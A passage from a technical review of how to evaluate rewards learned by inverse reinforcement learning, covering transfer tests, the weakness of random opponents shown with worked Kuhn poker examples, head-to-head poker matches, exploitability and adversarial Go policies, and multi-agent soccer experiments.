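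The reason for the failure with SAC is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to SAC's bonus for randomness, which they show can leave a trace of the old policy in the reward. But their proof assumes that the expert maximised the true reward without this bonus, while the learner's algorithm includes it. If both include it, as in the original theory of AIRL, the extra term cancels. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the failure to the variance from reusing old experience. Testing an algorithm that reuses experience without a randomness bonus could distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its training signal faded during imitation, so the test did not settle the question.

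The *f-IRL* result suggests that using SAC doesn't always make a reward transfer poorly. The method used SAC for the expert, the reward learner and the new agents, and its reward transferred about as well as the original AIRL reward. This fits the idea that a mismatch between expert and learner causes poor transfer, although f-IRL differs from AIRL in other ways too.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

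Restricting the reward to states is one way to prevent a bad transfer. Another is to collect demonstrations under several dynamics, which also works for rewards that depend on actions. If the expert in the two-door building goes left in one layout and right in the other, a simple reward for going left can't explain both choices.

But two environments aren't always enough. The state-only reward that gives 1 in the hall, 0 in the goal room and −1 in the empty room fits the expert in both layouts but fails once the agent can wait. A demonstration in a building that allows waiting would reveal the problem, because the expert would keep walking to the goal room. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that two experts can be enough for any change, but it requires their dynamics to be sufficiently different because of cases like this.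 A hundred environments that all have the same gap, such as not allowing waiting, may be less informative than two well-chosen ones.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) have the learner repeatedly select an environment in which the expert's next demonstration should reveal as much as possible about the reward. They report that this makes the learned reward more robust and reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The expert must be able to act in each new environment, which is easy in a simulator but may be difficult with a person and a real robot.

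### A reward that failed without any change

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, studied changes of task. They split the reward into a known part for what the agent should achieve and an unknown part for how it should behave while doing it. For example, a household robot told to take out the rubbish should also handle fragile objects with care. They call the unknown part the common-sense reward and want to learn it once and reuse it for new tasks.

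The researchers used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. All the tasks have the same kinds of observation and action, so the same reward network can run in each of them. The researchers wrote two simple common-sense rewards. One penalises the gripper in proportion to how far its speed is from a target of 0.8. The other penalises the action in proportion to how far its size, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its components, is from a target of 3. Both should be easy to transfer, because neither depends on the task and the reward for action size doesn't depend on the state either.

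The researchers trained an expert on the known and unknown rewards together and recorded 60,000 trajectories. They then used a variant of AIRL to learn the unknown reward from these trajectories. The agent trained alongside the learned reward moved as intended. But when the researchers froze that reward and used SAC to train a new agent on the same task with the same target, the new agent didn't acquire the behaviour. The same happened on two other tasks. All the agents completed the main task every time, so a test that checked only task success would have missed the failure.

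For gripper speed, the correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18. Together with the failed retraining, this is strong evidence that the network hadn't learned to reward the right speed. The low correlation alone wouldn't prove that the reward is bad, because harmless reward shaping can also lower the correlation.

If a reward can't train a new agent in the original environment, its failure in a changed environment doesn't show that the change caused the failure.

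### New targets and new tasks

Glazer and colleagues then learned a reward from five experts at once, each with a different target for the same task, such as a drawer in a different position. Each target had its own policy, but all five policies shared one common-sense reward. They trained new agents on this reward with new targets and with other tasks.

Each pair in the table gives the new agent's gripper speed and action size, as fractions of their targets. Rows show the task used to learn the reward, and columns show the task the new agent trained on.

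| Learned on | Reach round a wall | Press a button behind a wall | Close a drawer | Push an object back | Press a coffee button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach round a wall | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.58 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.36 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.59 |
| Close a drawer | 0.34 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.24 / 0.57 |
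| Push an object back | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Press a coffee button | 0.28 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.92 |

On the diagonal, where the task is the same but the target is new, the agents came within 18% of the desired speed and 10% of the desired action size. The five experts together supplied 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the single expert had supplied earlier, so the improvement probably came from variety rather than more data.

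Off the diagonal, the average is 0.33 for speed and 0.56 for action size. In the team's later experiments, an agent trained only on the known task reward got similar results. Its average speed was 0.32 and its average action size was 1.57, which are 0.40 and 0.52 as fractions of the targets. The 0.56 for action size is therefore not good evidence of partial transfer. On this evidence, the learned rewards had little or no useful effect on new tasks.

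The comparison is only rough, because those two figures come from another task, and some tasks need faster movements than others. For a reliable comparison, the researchers would have to train an agent on the known reward alone in each of the five tasks. This agent is the control when a learned reward supplies only part of the total reward.

### Learning from many tasks

The repair was to learn the common-sense reward from six different tasks with five targets each. Glazer and colleagues then trained new agents on a task that hadn't contributed any demonstrations:

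| Agent on the unseen task | Gripper speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, true common-sense reward | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 2.95 ± 0.01 |
| New agent, learned common-sense reward | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 2.75 ± 0.18 |
| New agent, task reward only | 0.32 ± 0.16 | 1.57 ± 0.48 |

The control here comes from the right task, so the gain is easy to measure. New agents trained on the learned reward closed about 76% of the gap to the expert in speed and 86% in action size, and they still succeeded at the task in about 99% of attempts or more. The learned reward's correlation with the true common-sense reward rose to 0.88 for speed and was 0.81 for action size.

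The researchers' explanation is that a shared reward can't fit the quirks of one task if it has to distinguish experts from learners in all of them. In the drawer task, for example, a network could reward positions that the expert often visits on its way to the drawer. That wouldn't help recognise an expert in the coffee machine task, but rewarding movement at the right speed would.

Knowing the task reward also seems to have been important. A multi-task version of AIRL that had to learn the whole reward completed the task in only 64% to 68% of attempts, even though it received demonstrations from the test task. The results support learning a shared part of a reward from varied tasks, but they don't show whether variety would be enough when the goal itself is unknown. Both hidden rewards were also very simple, whereas a rule about fragile objects may depend on situations that never arise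 in the training tasks.

### Choosing the change

A transfer test is informative only if the change is large enough that the old behaviour no longer works, but small enough that the task is still possible. To check this, researchers can run the old policy in the changed environment without further training, and train a new agent there on the true reward. The old policy should fail and the new agent should succeed.

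If the old policy still works in the changed environment, a reward that merely encourages copying the expert can pass the test. Suppose an agent trained on the learned reward reaches the goal in 60% of episodes in a new maze. This is encouraging if the old policy reaches it in 5%, but it is no evidence of transfer if the old policy also reaches it in 60%. The old policy must also have been good in the original environment, as GAIL's was on the healthy ant. Otherwise, its failure in the new environment can't be attributed to the change. If the agent trained on the true reward fails, the new environment may be too hard for the algorithm, so a failure on the learned reward can't count against that reward.

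Even when both reference agents behave as they should, the test can make an accurately learned reward look wrong. Suppose the designers move the goal, but the reward network receives only the agent's position. A perfect copy of the original reward would then send a new agent to the old location. The agent trained on the true reward wouldn't reveal the problem, because the designers would have updated its reward with the new location. Moving the wall instead, as Fu and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If the goal has to move, the network must receive the goal's location as an input, and the training data should include several goal locations.

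It also helps to test changes in the results of actions separately from changes that lead the agent into unfamiliar states. After the two rooms swap places, the agent sees the same hall and rooms, and only the results of its actions differ. A failure after the swap suggests that the reward depends on the old dynamics. A moved wall can send the agent through parts of the maze that the expert never visited, where a reward network's output may be arbitrary. A reward that works after the swap but fails in the maze probably needs broader data more than a different form.

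No single change covers every use, so the best choice is the one closest to the planned use, such as a worn joint or a heavier load for a robot, or a new opponent in a game. The researchers should first retrain in the original environment, with the same algorithm and number of steps as in the changed one. They should report each change separately, because averaging the results from the two-door building and its mirror image would make a reward for going left look half right.

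## Random opponents and head-to-head play

In a two-player game, researchers who train a new agent on a learned reward must also choose its opponent. The easiest choice is a player that moves at random, which takes no effort to build and works in any game. But a rising learning curve against a random opponent shows very little, because crude strategies also beat random play. A weak agent can even win more against a random opponent than a strong agent does, so researchers who compare two learned rewards this way may pick the worse reward.

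### A worked example in three-card poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to check this by hand. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck (jack, queen, king). The first player either checks (stays in without betting) or bets 1 chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding 1 chip, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins 1 chip from the other, or 2 chips if there was a bet.

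Suppose a random player chooses each option with probability one half, and a blind bettor always bets or calls without looking at its card. When these two show their cards, each is equally likely to have the higher one, so those hands are worth nothing to the blind bettor on average. It makes all its money when the random player folds:

1. When the blind bettor acts first, it bets. The random player folds half the time, so the blind bettor wins ½ × 1 = 0.5 chips a hand.
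2. When the blind bettor acts second, the random player checks half the time. The blind bettor then bets, which is again worth 0.5. The other half of the time the random player bets and the blind bettor calls, which is worth 0. The average is 0.25.
3. Over both seats, the blind bettor wins (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375 chips a hand.

An equilibrium player is much stronger. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average over both seats, whoever the opponent is. Kuhn poker has a whole family of such strategies, and this is the simplest:

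- Acting first, always check. If the opponent then bets, call with a king, call with a queen one time in three, and fold a jack.
- Acting second, respond to a bet in the same way. After a check, bet with a king, check with a queen, and bet with a jack one time in three as a bluff.

The table gives this player's average winnings with each card, in chips:

| Card | Against random, acting first | Against random, acting second | Against the blind bettor, either seat |
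|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1.00 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Queen | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| King | +1.50 | +1.75 | +2.00 |
| Average | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.11 |

When the equilibrium player holds the queen in the first seat, it checks. Half the time the random player checks too, and the equilibrium player breaks even on average because the queen beats a jack as often as it loses to a king. The other half of the time the random player bets. The equilibrium player then breaks even on average when it calls, but two times out of three it folds and loses a chip. With the queen, it therefore loses an average of ½ × ⅔ × 1 = 0.33 chips. Against the blind bettor, who always bets, the average loss is 0.67 chips.

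Over both seats, this equilibrium player wins 0.11 chips a hand from the random player. Other strategies in the family, which also bluff with some jacks when acting first and call with more queens, win up to 0.17. The blind bettor wins more than twice as much from the same opponent but loses 0.11 chips a hand to the equilibrium player. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated the same 0.11 in both seats for the equilibrium that bluffs most.

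The equilibrium player does so badly against the random player because it keeps folding to bets that are unrelated to the random player's cards. The same pattern appears in Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting. According to Murgoci and colleagues, an equilibrium player in that game wins about 0.66 chips a hand from a random player, while the best strategy against a random player would win 2.375.

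### What an agent learns from a random opponent

The blind bettor is close to the best possible strategy against the random player in Kuhn poker. Its only mistake is not folding a jack when the opponent bets. A "careful bettor" that does fold loses 1 chip instead of 2 in those hands and wins an average of 0.458 chips a hand overall, the most any strategy can win against the random player.

The table below shows how the three strategies do against each opponent. Each number is the row player's result in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

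| Player | Against random | Against the blind bettor | Against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind bettor | +0.375 | 0 | −0.111 |
| Careful bettor | +0.458 | +0.167 | −0.028 to −0.111 |
| Equilibrium player | +0.111 to +0.167 | +0.111 | 0 |

So an agent that trains against the random player on the game's true payoff and learns perfectly becomes the careful bettor. The reward and the training are both sound, but they produce the best strategy against an opponent that nobody cares about.

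Suppose a learned reward makes a new agent play like the equilibrium player. Its learning curve against the random player would level off at 0.17 at most, far below the 0.458 of the agent trained on the true payoff. The learned reward's normalised score would be at most 0.36, even though the agent trained on it would beat the agent trained on the true payoff in a direct match.

Replacing the random player with a slightly better one doesn't necessarily help. The careful bettor wins more from the blind bettor than the equilibrium player does, but loses to the equilibrium player.

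Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) compared three algorithms on Leduc hold'em using RLCard, a free software toolkit for training agents on card games. They trained DQN, which estimates the value of each action, against a random opponent. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) learns by playing against itself while imitating its own average past behaviour. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) repeatedly works through the whole game, shifting towards the actions that would have done better, and gradually approaches an equilibrium.

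DQN, NFSP and CFR did about equally well against a random opponent. When they played each other, DQN lost 1.07 big blinds a hand to NFSP and 1.25 to CFR. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) The researchers found that the DQN agent raised or called at almost every decision, much like the blind bettor. They concluded that results against random agents give a sense of whether an agent is improving but are not enough to evaluate an algorithm.

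A random opponent is useful as a first check. If a new agent can't beat a player that ignores its cards, either the learned reward or the training has failed, and the researchers can look for the fault before running more demanding tests. Passing this check is very weak evidence that both worked. Exploiting weak players is also a skill in its own right, and Murgoci and colleagues trained an agent for it. In Leduc hold'em, their agent won about 1.1 big blinds a hand from a set of flawed players, roughly twice as much as a more conventional agent, while both came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. Tests against beginners are appropriate if a developer wants an agent that profits from them, but the tests should include more than one kind of beginner, preferably with some who base their play on their cards.

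### How H-AIRL changes AIRL

Silue and colleagues faced this problem when they learned a reward from recorded games between strong human poker players. Their method, H-AIRL, adds a copying loss to the policy training of basic AIRL:

policy loss = (1 − α)(log π − f) + α × copying loss

Here f is again the learned reward and π is the policy's action probability. The copying loss is high when the policy gives low probability to the expert's recorded actions. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary AIRL, and setting it to 1 gives behavioural cloning.

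If the true reward is known for the demonstrations, H-AIRL can also fit the learned reward to it:

reward loss = (1 − β) × discriminator loss + β × (f − r)²

where r is the true reward and the last term is an average over the expert's steps.

Because of the copying loss, the agent soon behaves so much like the expert that the discriminator receives few examples of bad actions and may overfit. To prevent this, the researchers add random noise to the agent's actions before passing them to the discriminator. The noise ranges from strong to almost none within each batch. This should help with the shortage of bad examples that McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah. But the noise changes only the actions, so the discriminator still receives few of the states that a beginner would reach.

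The researchers varied these settings one at a time on MountainCar, with ten runs for each value. A little copying (α of about 0.1) improved the co-trained agent considerably, but with α = 1 the discriminator could not learn a meaningful reward. Fitting the true reward also helped when β was about 0.25 but did harm when β was 1.

### Retraining on the control tasks

The first tests used six tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of environments: Pendulum, Ant, HalfCheetah, Acrobot, LunarLander and MountainCar. Silue and colleagues took demonstrations from trained agents, learned a reward from them with each method, and trained separate agents on the finished rewards. They plotted the true return over ten training runs. On every task, agents trained on H-AIRL's reward did at least as well as those trained on AIRL's.

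MountainCar shows the difference most clearly. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step it can push left, push right or coast. The researchers mapped which action had the highest learned reward at each position and speed. On AIRL's map, pushing right was best in most places and coasting was never best. New agents trained on this reward never learned to rock back and forth. On H-AIRL's map, each action was best in some region, and new agents reached the goal.

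Such a map helps with diagnosis but can't replace retraining, because it shows only the immediate reward for each action, and shaping could make a good reward look lopsided. The missing coasting region is probably harmless, because a car can get out of the valley by always pushing in the direction it is already moving. The strong preference for pushing right is a more likely cause of the failure, and the retraining curves confirm that something was wrong with the reward.

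A bigger problem with the comparison is that when β is above 0, H-AIRL sees the true reward on the expert's steps and AIRL does not. Silue and colleagues state that they used no such supervision in poker, which suggests that they did use it on at least some of the Gymnasium tasks, so part of H-AIRL's advantage there may come from the extra information. In MountainCar the true reward provides little information, because it is −1 on every step whatever the car does, but in HalfCheetah it measures how fast the robot is running. The poker experiment is a cleaner test in this respect.

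### From human poker records to a head-to-head test

The poker game was heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Each of the two players has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, in which the size of each bet is fixed. Before seeing any cards, one player pays the small blind and the other pays the big blind, which is twice the size. The data came from a public archive of online games and contained over a million decisions by strong amateurs and professionals, including a world champion.

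Silue and colleagues used DQN to train new agents on each frozen reward against a random opponent. The resulting curves were less informative, so the researchers also played these agents directly against one trained on the standard reward, which is the chips won or lost in each hand. An agent that plays a copy of itself breaks even over both seats, so a result of zero means that the two rewards trained equally good players, at least for this match.

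The toolkit simulated 1,000,000 tournaments across 20 random seeds. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h):

| Reward used to train the new agent | Result against the agent trained on the payoff |
|---|---|
| H-AIRL | +96 ± 14 |
| AIRL | −693 ± 34 |

The ± figures are standard errors, though they may reflect luck in the cards dealt more than differences between separately learned rewards. Both results differ significantly from zero in the researchers' test (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

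This is much better evidence than the learning curve. It is also better evidence about the reward than H-AIRL's closer agreement with the human players' actions during reward learning, because the copying loss directly improves that agreement. The new DQN agents were trained without a copying loss, so their results depend on the frozen reward.

### Reading −693 and +96

A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 mbb as the small blind. *OpenHoldem* (2020) gives the average loss as 750 mbb/h. The agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 mbb/h, which is 57 mbb/h better than always folding, but this difference is less than two standard errors.

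The agent may have folded a lot, or it may have played many hands and lost some of them heavily. The average alone isn't enough to tell which, or to tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Scoring both players on AIRL's learned reward could help settle the second question.

H-AIRL's +96 mbb/h looks impressive by the standards of professional poker, where players consider 50 mbb/h a sizable margin, according to Silue and colleagues. The margin between competent programs is often smaller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), two versions of NFSP lost about 50 and 20 mbb/h to another poker program, SmooCT, at limit hold'em, and the paper describes NFSP as competitive with superhuman programs.

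But these comparisons involve strong players on both sides. Margins between weak players can be enormous because their mistakes lose so many chips. In Zha and colleagues' tournaments, NFSP beat DQN at no-limit hold'em by 9.56 big blinds a hand, or 9,560 mbb/h, but that margin doesn't prove that NFSP had mastered the game. Whether +96 is a good result depends on how well the losing agent played.

### How strong was the losing agent?

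Silue and colleagues describe the opponent as RLCard's default DQN model. However, the only ready-made limit hold'em player listed in DATA Lab's *RLCard* documentation follows hand-written rules, so the researchers probably trained the DQN themselves with the toolkit's code. It presumably practised against a random opponent, since their other agents did and Zha and colleagues trained DQN that way.

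If so, the match was between two agents that had both practised against a random player, one trained on the payoff and the other on a learned reward. The Kuhn example shows why this puts the payoff at a disadvantage. An agent trained on it against a random player learns to bet on almost anything. A reward learned from experts can still lead the agent to play more like them, even though its practice opponent would never punish it for playing differently. The result is consistent with H-AIRL's reward being a better guide than the payoff when the only practice partner is a random player. It doesn't show that the reward would still be better if both agents had practised against competent opponents, and the payoff might well be the better guide in that case.

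There is little direct evidence on how well this kind of DQN plays limit hold'em, and it is mixed. In tournaments run by Zha and colleagues, DQN beat NFSP by 0.03 big blinds a hand over 10,000 games, which is effectively a tie. This is weak evidence that DQN plays well, because they had tuned both algorithms only lightly.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had language models with no special poker training play limit hold'em in RLCard against agents trained with four algorithms. Against DQN, the small model Qwen2.5-3B lost 232.5 chips over 100 games with a big blind of 2 chips. GPT-4.1-mini broke even, and o4-mini won 111 chips but lost to the other three algorithms. A hundred games is far too few to draw firm conclusions, even though the researchers played each set of 50 deals twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.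 Still, these results make it doubtful that DQN is a strong player.

Training against a better opponent may be enough to improve DQN. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained RLCard's DQN against CFR in a version of Leduc hold'em with a full 52-card deck. Both players learned at the same time. DQN won between 46% and 49% of hands for most of the training, which seems a great improvement on losing 1.25 big blinds a hand.

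The two figures aren't directly comparable, however. The games used different decks, and a player can win nearly half the hands and still lose a lot of money if the pots it loses are larger. CFR also hadn't trained long enough to reach an equilibrium. Still, the experiment shows that DQN doesn't have to practise against a random player, and researchers could easily train a more demanding opponent for a head-to-head test.

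### The missing folds

The poker records contain no folds because players don't show the cards they fold, so Silue and colleagues couldn't reconstruct what an expert had been holding. They list this as a limitation, and it affects more than the amount of data.

AIRL's discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. If the expert never folds in the data but the agent sometimes does, every fold identifies the agent, so the learned reward for folding should become very low. A new agent trained on that reward would avoid folding, even with a hopeless hand. The records may also make calling look better than it is. If a player calls once and folds later, their cards are never shown, so the earlier call with a weak hand probably drops out of the data too.

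An opponent that raises and calls too often may not expose a weakness in folding. In Kuhn poker, the blind bettor never folds. It loses nothing against another blind bettor, who makes the same mistake, but it loses 0.11 chips a hand to an equilibrium player. H-AIRL's +96 therefore can't rule out a serious weakness in folding that a better opponent would exploit. But the folds missing from the records can't be the whole reason for AIRL's heavy losses, because H-AIRL learned from the same records and won.

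A simple addition would be to report how often each agent folds, calls and raises. If the agent trained on H-AIRL's reward hardly ever folded, a reader would know to be cautious about the result.

### Making a head-to-head test more informative

The choice of training opponents should come first. Both agents need to train against the same opponents, which should be good enough to exploit obvious mistakes. One option is self-play, where each agent trains against copies of itself or its earlier versions, but then each player's learned reward has to make sense in the situations the other player creates. A fixed opponent, such as an approximate equilibrium player where one exists, makes the two training runs easier to compare.

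Before the match, the researchers can measure the strength of the agent trained on the standard reward by playing it against trivial strategies, such as always folding, always calling or always raising. Suppose a player that always calls wins 90 mbb/h against it. A result of +96 mbb/h against it by an agent trained on a learned reward would then be almost no evidence that the learned reward is good. If the player that always calls loses 400 mbb/h instead, the same +96 would be much stronger evidence, though still from only one opponent. These matches require no training. An agent trained on a control reward, such as a random one, would be a stricter comparison.

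The matches should also include a player trained by behavioural cloning, since imitating more than a million expert decisions might produce a decent player without a learned reward. The published match results cover only agents trained on the two learned rewards.

The agents should alternate seats. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both play an equilibrium strategy, so a test that always gave one agent the first seat would make it look worse than it is. Replaying the same deals with the seats swapped, as Dai and colleagues did, also cancels much of the luck of the deal.

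Even a well-run match gives a result for only one pair of agents. H-AIRL beat the DQN and AIRL lost to it, but adding the two margins doesn't predict how H-AIRL would do against AIRL. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that in limit hold'em, results from direct matches have no discernible relation to how much a player would lose to its worst possible opponent.

### An opponent that several methods can beat

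Another weakness of matches against a fixed opponent is that they stop distinguishing between agents once all of them can win. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in the strategy game StarCraft II in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*. Two units must cooperate to defeat a more powerful enemy that the game's built-in program controls. One unit acts as an expert that knows the true reward, and the other must learn to cooperate with it.

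The researchers compared their method, BISIRL, with three others. MA-IRL learns from demonstrations based on both units' true rewards. CIRL assumes that both units have the same reward. ML-IRL learns from demonstrations recorded in advance, so it doesn't account for how the two units influence each other while learning. After each update, the researchers computed policies from the current learned rewards and played 100 games with them. They did the same with the true rewards for comparison.

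BISIRL, MA-IRL and CIRL all reached the same win rate as the policies trained on the true rewards, but ML-IRL did not. So the test detected the worst method but couldn't rank the other three. Those three also had nearly equal true returns: 18.87 for BISIRL, 18.89 for MA-IRL and 18.94 for CIRL. The true return was 19.01 for the policies trained on the true rewards and 17.56 for ML-IRL.

The three methods' tied win rates give no reason to prefer BISIRL, but the paper's other experiments show that the methods are not equally good. In a simulation where a robot and a person move towards different destinations, the robot's return was −20.2 with the true rewards, −21.1 with BISIRL and −54.2 with CIRL. CIRL assumes that everyone has the same reward, which is correct in the StarCraft task, where both units want to defeat the enemy, but wrong when their interests differ.

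The tie is a good result for the StarCraft task itself, since all three methods did what the task required. Comparing them further would take a stronger enemy or a finer measure, such as how much health the units have left when they win. More games would also help if the remaining differences are small. At a 95% win rate, for example, 100 games give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a real difference of 1 or 2 points. But if every method wins almost every game, more games only make the estimates of tiny differences more precise, and testing against a harder opponent will usually show more about the rewards.

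## Testing against more than one opponent

The agent trained on H-AIRL's poker reward won 96 mbb/h against a single opponent. That result doesn't show how it would do against others, and a match against a stronger opponent would only partly show this, because a player can beat a strong opponent and lose to a weak one, or have a serious weakness that none of the opponents in a test exploits.

### Strength can run in a circle

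In some games A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock, paper, scissors is the familiar example, but it also happens in Kuhn poker, the three-card game. Take three simple players:

- The bluffer bets whenever nobody has bet yet. If the opponent bets first, it calls with a king and folds anything else.
- The cautious player bets or calls only with a king.
- The caller never bets, but calls a bet with a king or a queen.

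The table gives the row player's winnings in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

| Player | Against the bluffer | Against the cautious player | Against the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 0 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Cautious player | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Caller | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |

The bluffer beats the cautious player, who keeps folding. The cautious player beats the caller, who calls bets with a queen and loses to kings. The caller beats the bluffer by calling its bluffs.

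Suppose a learned reward trains an agent to play like the caller. The learned reward looks better than the game's payoff if the agent trained on the payoff has become a bluffer, and worse if that agent has become a cautious player.

Averaging over several opponents doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which opponents are in the pool. With one of each type of player, the caller comes first and the bluffer last. Adding another two cautious players reverses the order.

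### Best response and exploitability

A best response to a policy is the strategy that wins the most against it. Exploitability is the amount that a best response wins. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the players alternate seats:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π)

Here π is the policy under test, σ is any opposing strategy, and u(σ, π) is what σ wins from π per hand, averaged over both seats. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. If the players don't alternate seats, the equilibrium result for that seat has to be subtracted first.

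In Kuhn poker, the blind bettor always bets or calls, so the best response to it is simple. With a king, the responder bets or calls and wins 2 chips. With a queen, it calls and wins 2 as often as it loses 2. With a jack, it checks if it acts first, then folds to the bet and loses 1. The blind bettor therefore loses an average of (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or one third of a chip, per hand in either seat. Equilibrium play loses nothing on average over both seats.

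The careful bettor, which folds a jack to a bet, also loses one third of a chip to its best response. That opponent never bets, so the careful bettor never folds a jack against it. The careful bettor beats the blind bettor in a direct match but does no better in the worst case. In the circle of three players, the caller loses 0.17 chips to its best response, the cautious player 0.25 and the bluffer 0.42. Exploitability can therefore rank players whose direct matches form a circle.

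But exploitability is a property of the agent, so a bad result may not be caused by the learned reward. Even an agent trained on the true payoff learns to bet carefully if its training opponent plays at random. If an agent trained on a learned reward against the same opponent also loses one third of a chip, the choice of opponent is enough to explain the loss. Researchers should therefore compare the exploitability of the two agents.

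### When nobody can compute the best response

Most games are too large to calculate exploitability exactly. The most general substitute is to freeze the agent and train an opponent against it on the true payoff. Any reinforcement learning algorithm will do, since the frozen agent is part of the opponent's environment. If the opponent wins 200 mbb/h, the agent's exploitability is at least 200 mbb/h, apart from sampling error.

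If the opponent wins nothing, the agent may be robust or the opponent may be poorly trained. A useful check is to train the same kind of opponent against a player with an obvious flaw, such as one that always raises. If the opponent can't learn to beat that player, its failure to beat the agent is not evidence that the agent is robust.

In poker, a method called local best response needs less computation. Lisý and Bowling introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017). It uses the frozen agent's action probabilities to track how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand. At every decision it considers a few actions, estimates what each would win if nobody bet again, and takes the one with the highest estimate. *DeepStack* reports that this crude opponent could win over 3,000 mbb/h from leading no-limit programs, four times what they would have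 lost by folding every hand. It failed to beat DeepStack, but this doesn't prove that DeepStack's exploitability is zero, since a better opponent might succeed.

Another option is to test the agent against a varied pool of opponents, which could include players that always fold, call or raise, a clone of the expert, agents trained on the standard reward with other random seeds, and the dedicated opponent. The researchers should publish the whole table of results. The agent's worst result matters most because it also sets a lower bound on its exploitability.

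Training can also use strong opponents from the start. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, learn a reward by repeatedly comparing experts with equilibrium policies for the current reward. They find those policies by training each side against an opponent that is learning the best response. They prove that worst-case return has no misleading local maxima if the policy is a table with an entry for every state. Their chasing game, in which two predators hunt two prey on a 5-by-5 grid, has 390,625 states, so they use neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

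New agents could train on a frozen reward in the same way, which would keep them from specializing in beating random players. However, the opponent's best response would still be based on the learned reward, so the final test needs a separate opponent trained on the true payoff.

### The weakness of strong Go programs

KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of it. One opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, then captured the group because KataGo misjudged the danger. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

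The dedicated opponents don't play Go well in general. Human amateurs easily beat an early version, although they would have no chance against KataGo, so here too strength was not transitive. KataGo's record against people and other programs did not reveal the problem. A high win rate against a pool, however strong, therefore doesn't limit how exploitable an agent can be.

KataGo trained on the actual results of games, so its reward did not cause this weakness either. A learned reward that produced an agent with the same weakness might be as good as the real one.

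Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat every defended program. An opponent trained to attack one agent is therefore a poor test of another. Each agent in a comparison needs its own attacker, and all the attackers should get the same amount of training.

### Playing soccer on a recovered reward

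Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, tested recovered rewards in a game small enough to solve exactly. Two players move on a 4-by-5 grid with one ball, and the player with the ball can carry it into the goal or shoot from any square. In the observed game, the ball changed hands with probability 0.6 when both players landed on the same square. The players used minimax policies, which do as well as possible against an opponent's best response and are equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game like this one.

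The researchers assumed that an observer knows both players' exact action probabilities. Many rewards are consistent with those probabilities, so the method picks the most probable one under a prior, a guess made in advance. Each prior combines a guess about the rewards with a belief about how they relate to each other. The weakest guess assigned 0.8 points for having the ball anywhere, a better one used the goals' approximate locations, and the best used their exact locations. The stronger belief about how rewards relate was that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position, and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state.

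A new player, C, then computed a minimax policy for each recovered reward and played 10,000 rounds against a player using the true one. The researchers also changed how often the ball changes hands. These are C's shares of the games that somebody won:

| Basis of C's policy | Ball changes hands 40% of the time | Always | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Weak guess, with structure | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
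| Middling guess, no structure | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Best guess, no structure | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Random policy | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |
| Weak guess, no structure | 0% | 0% | 0% |

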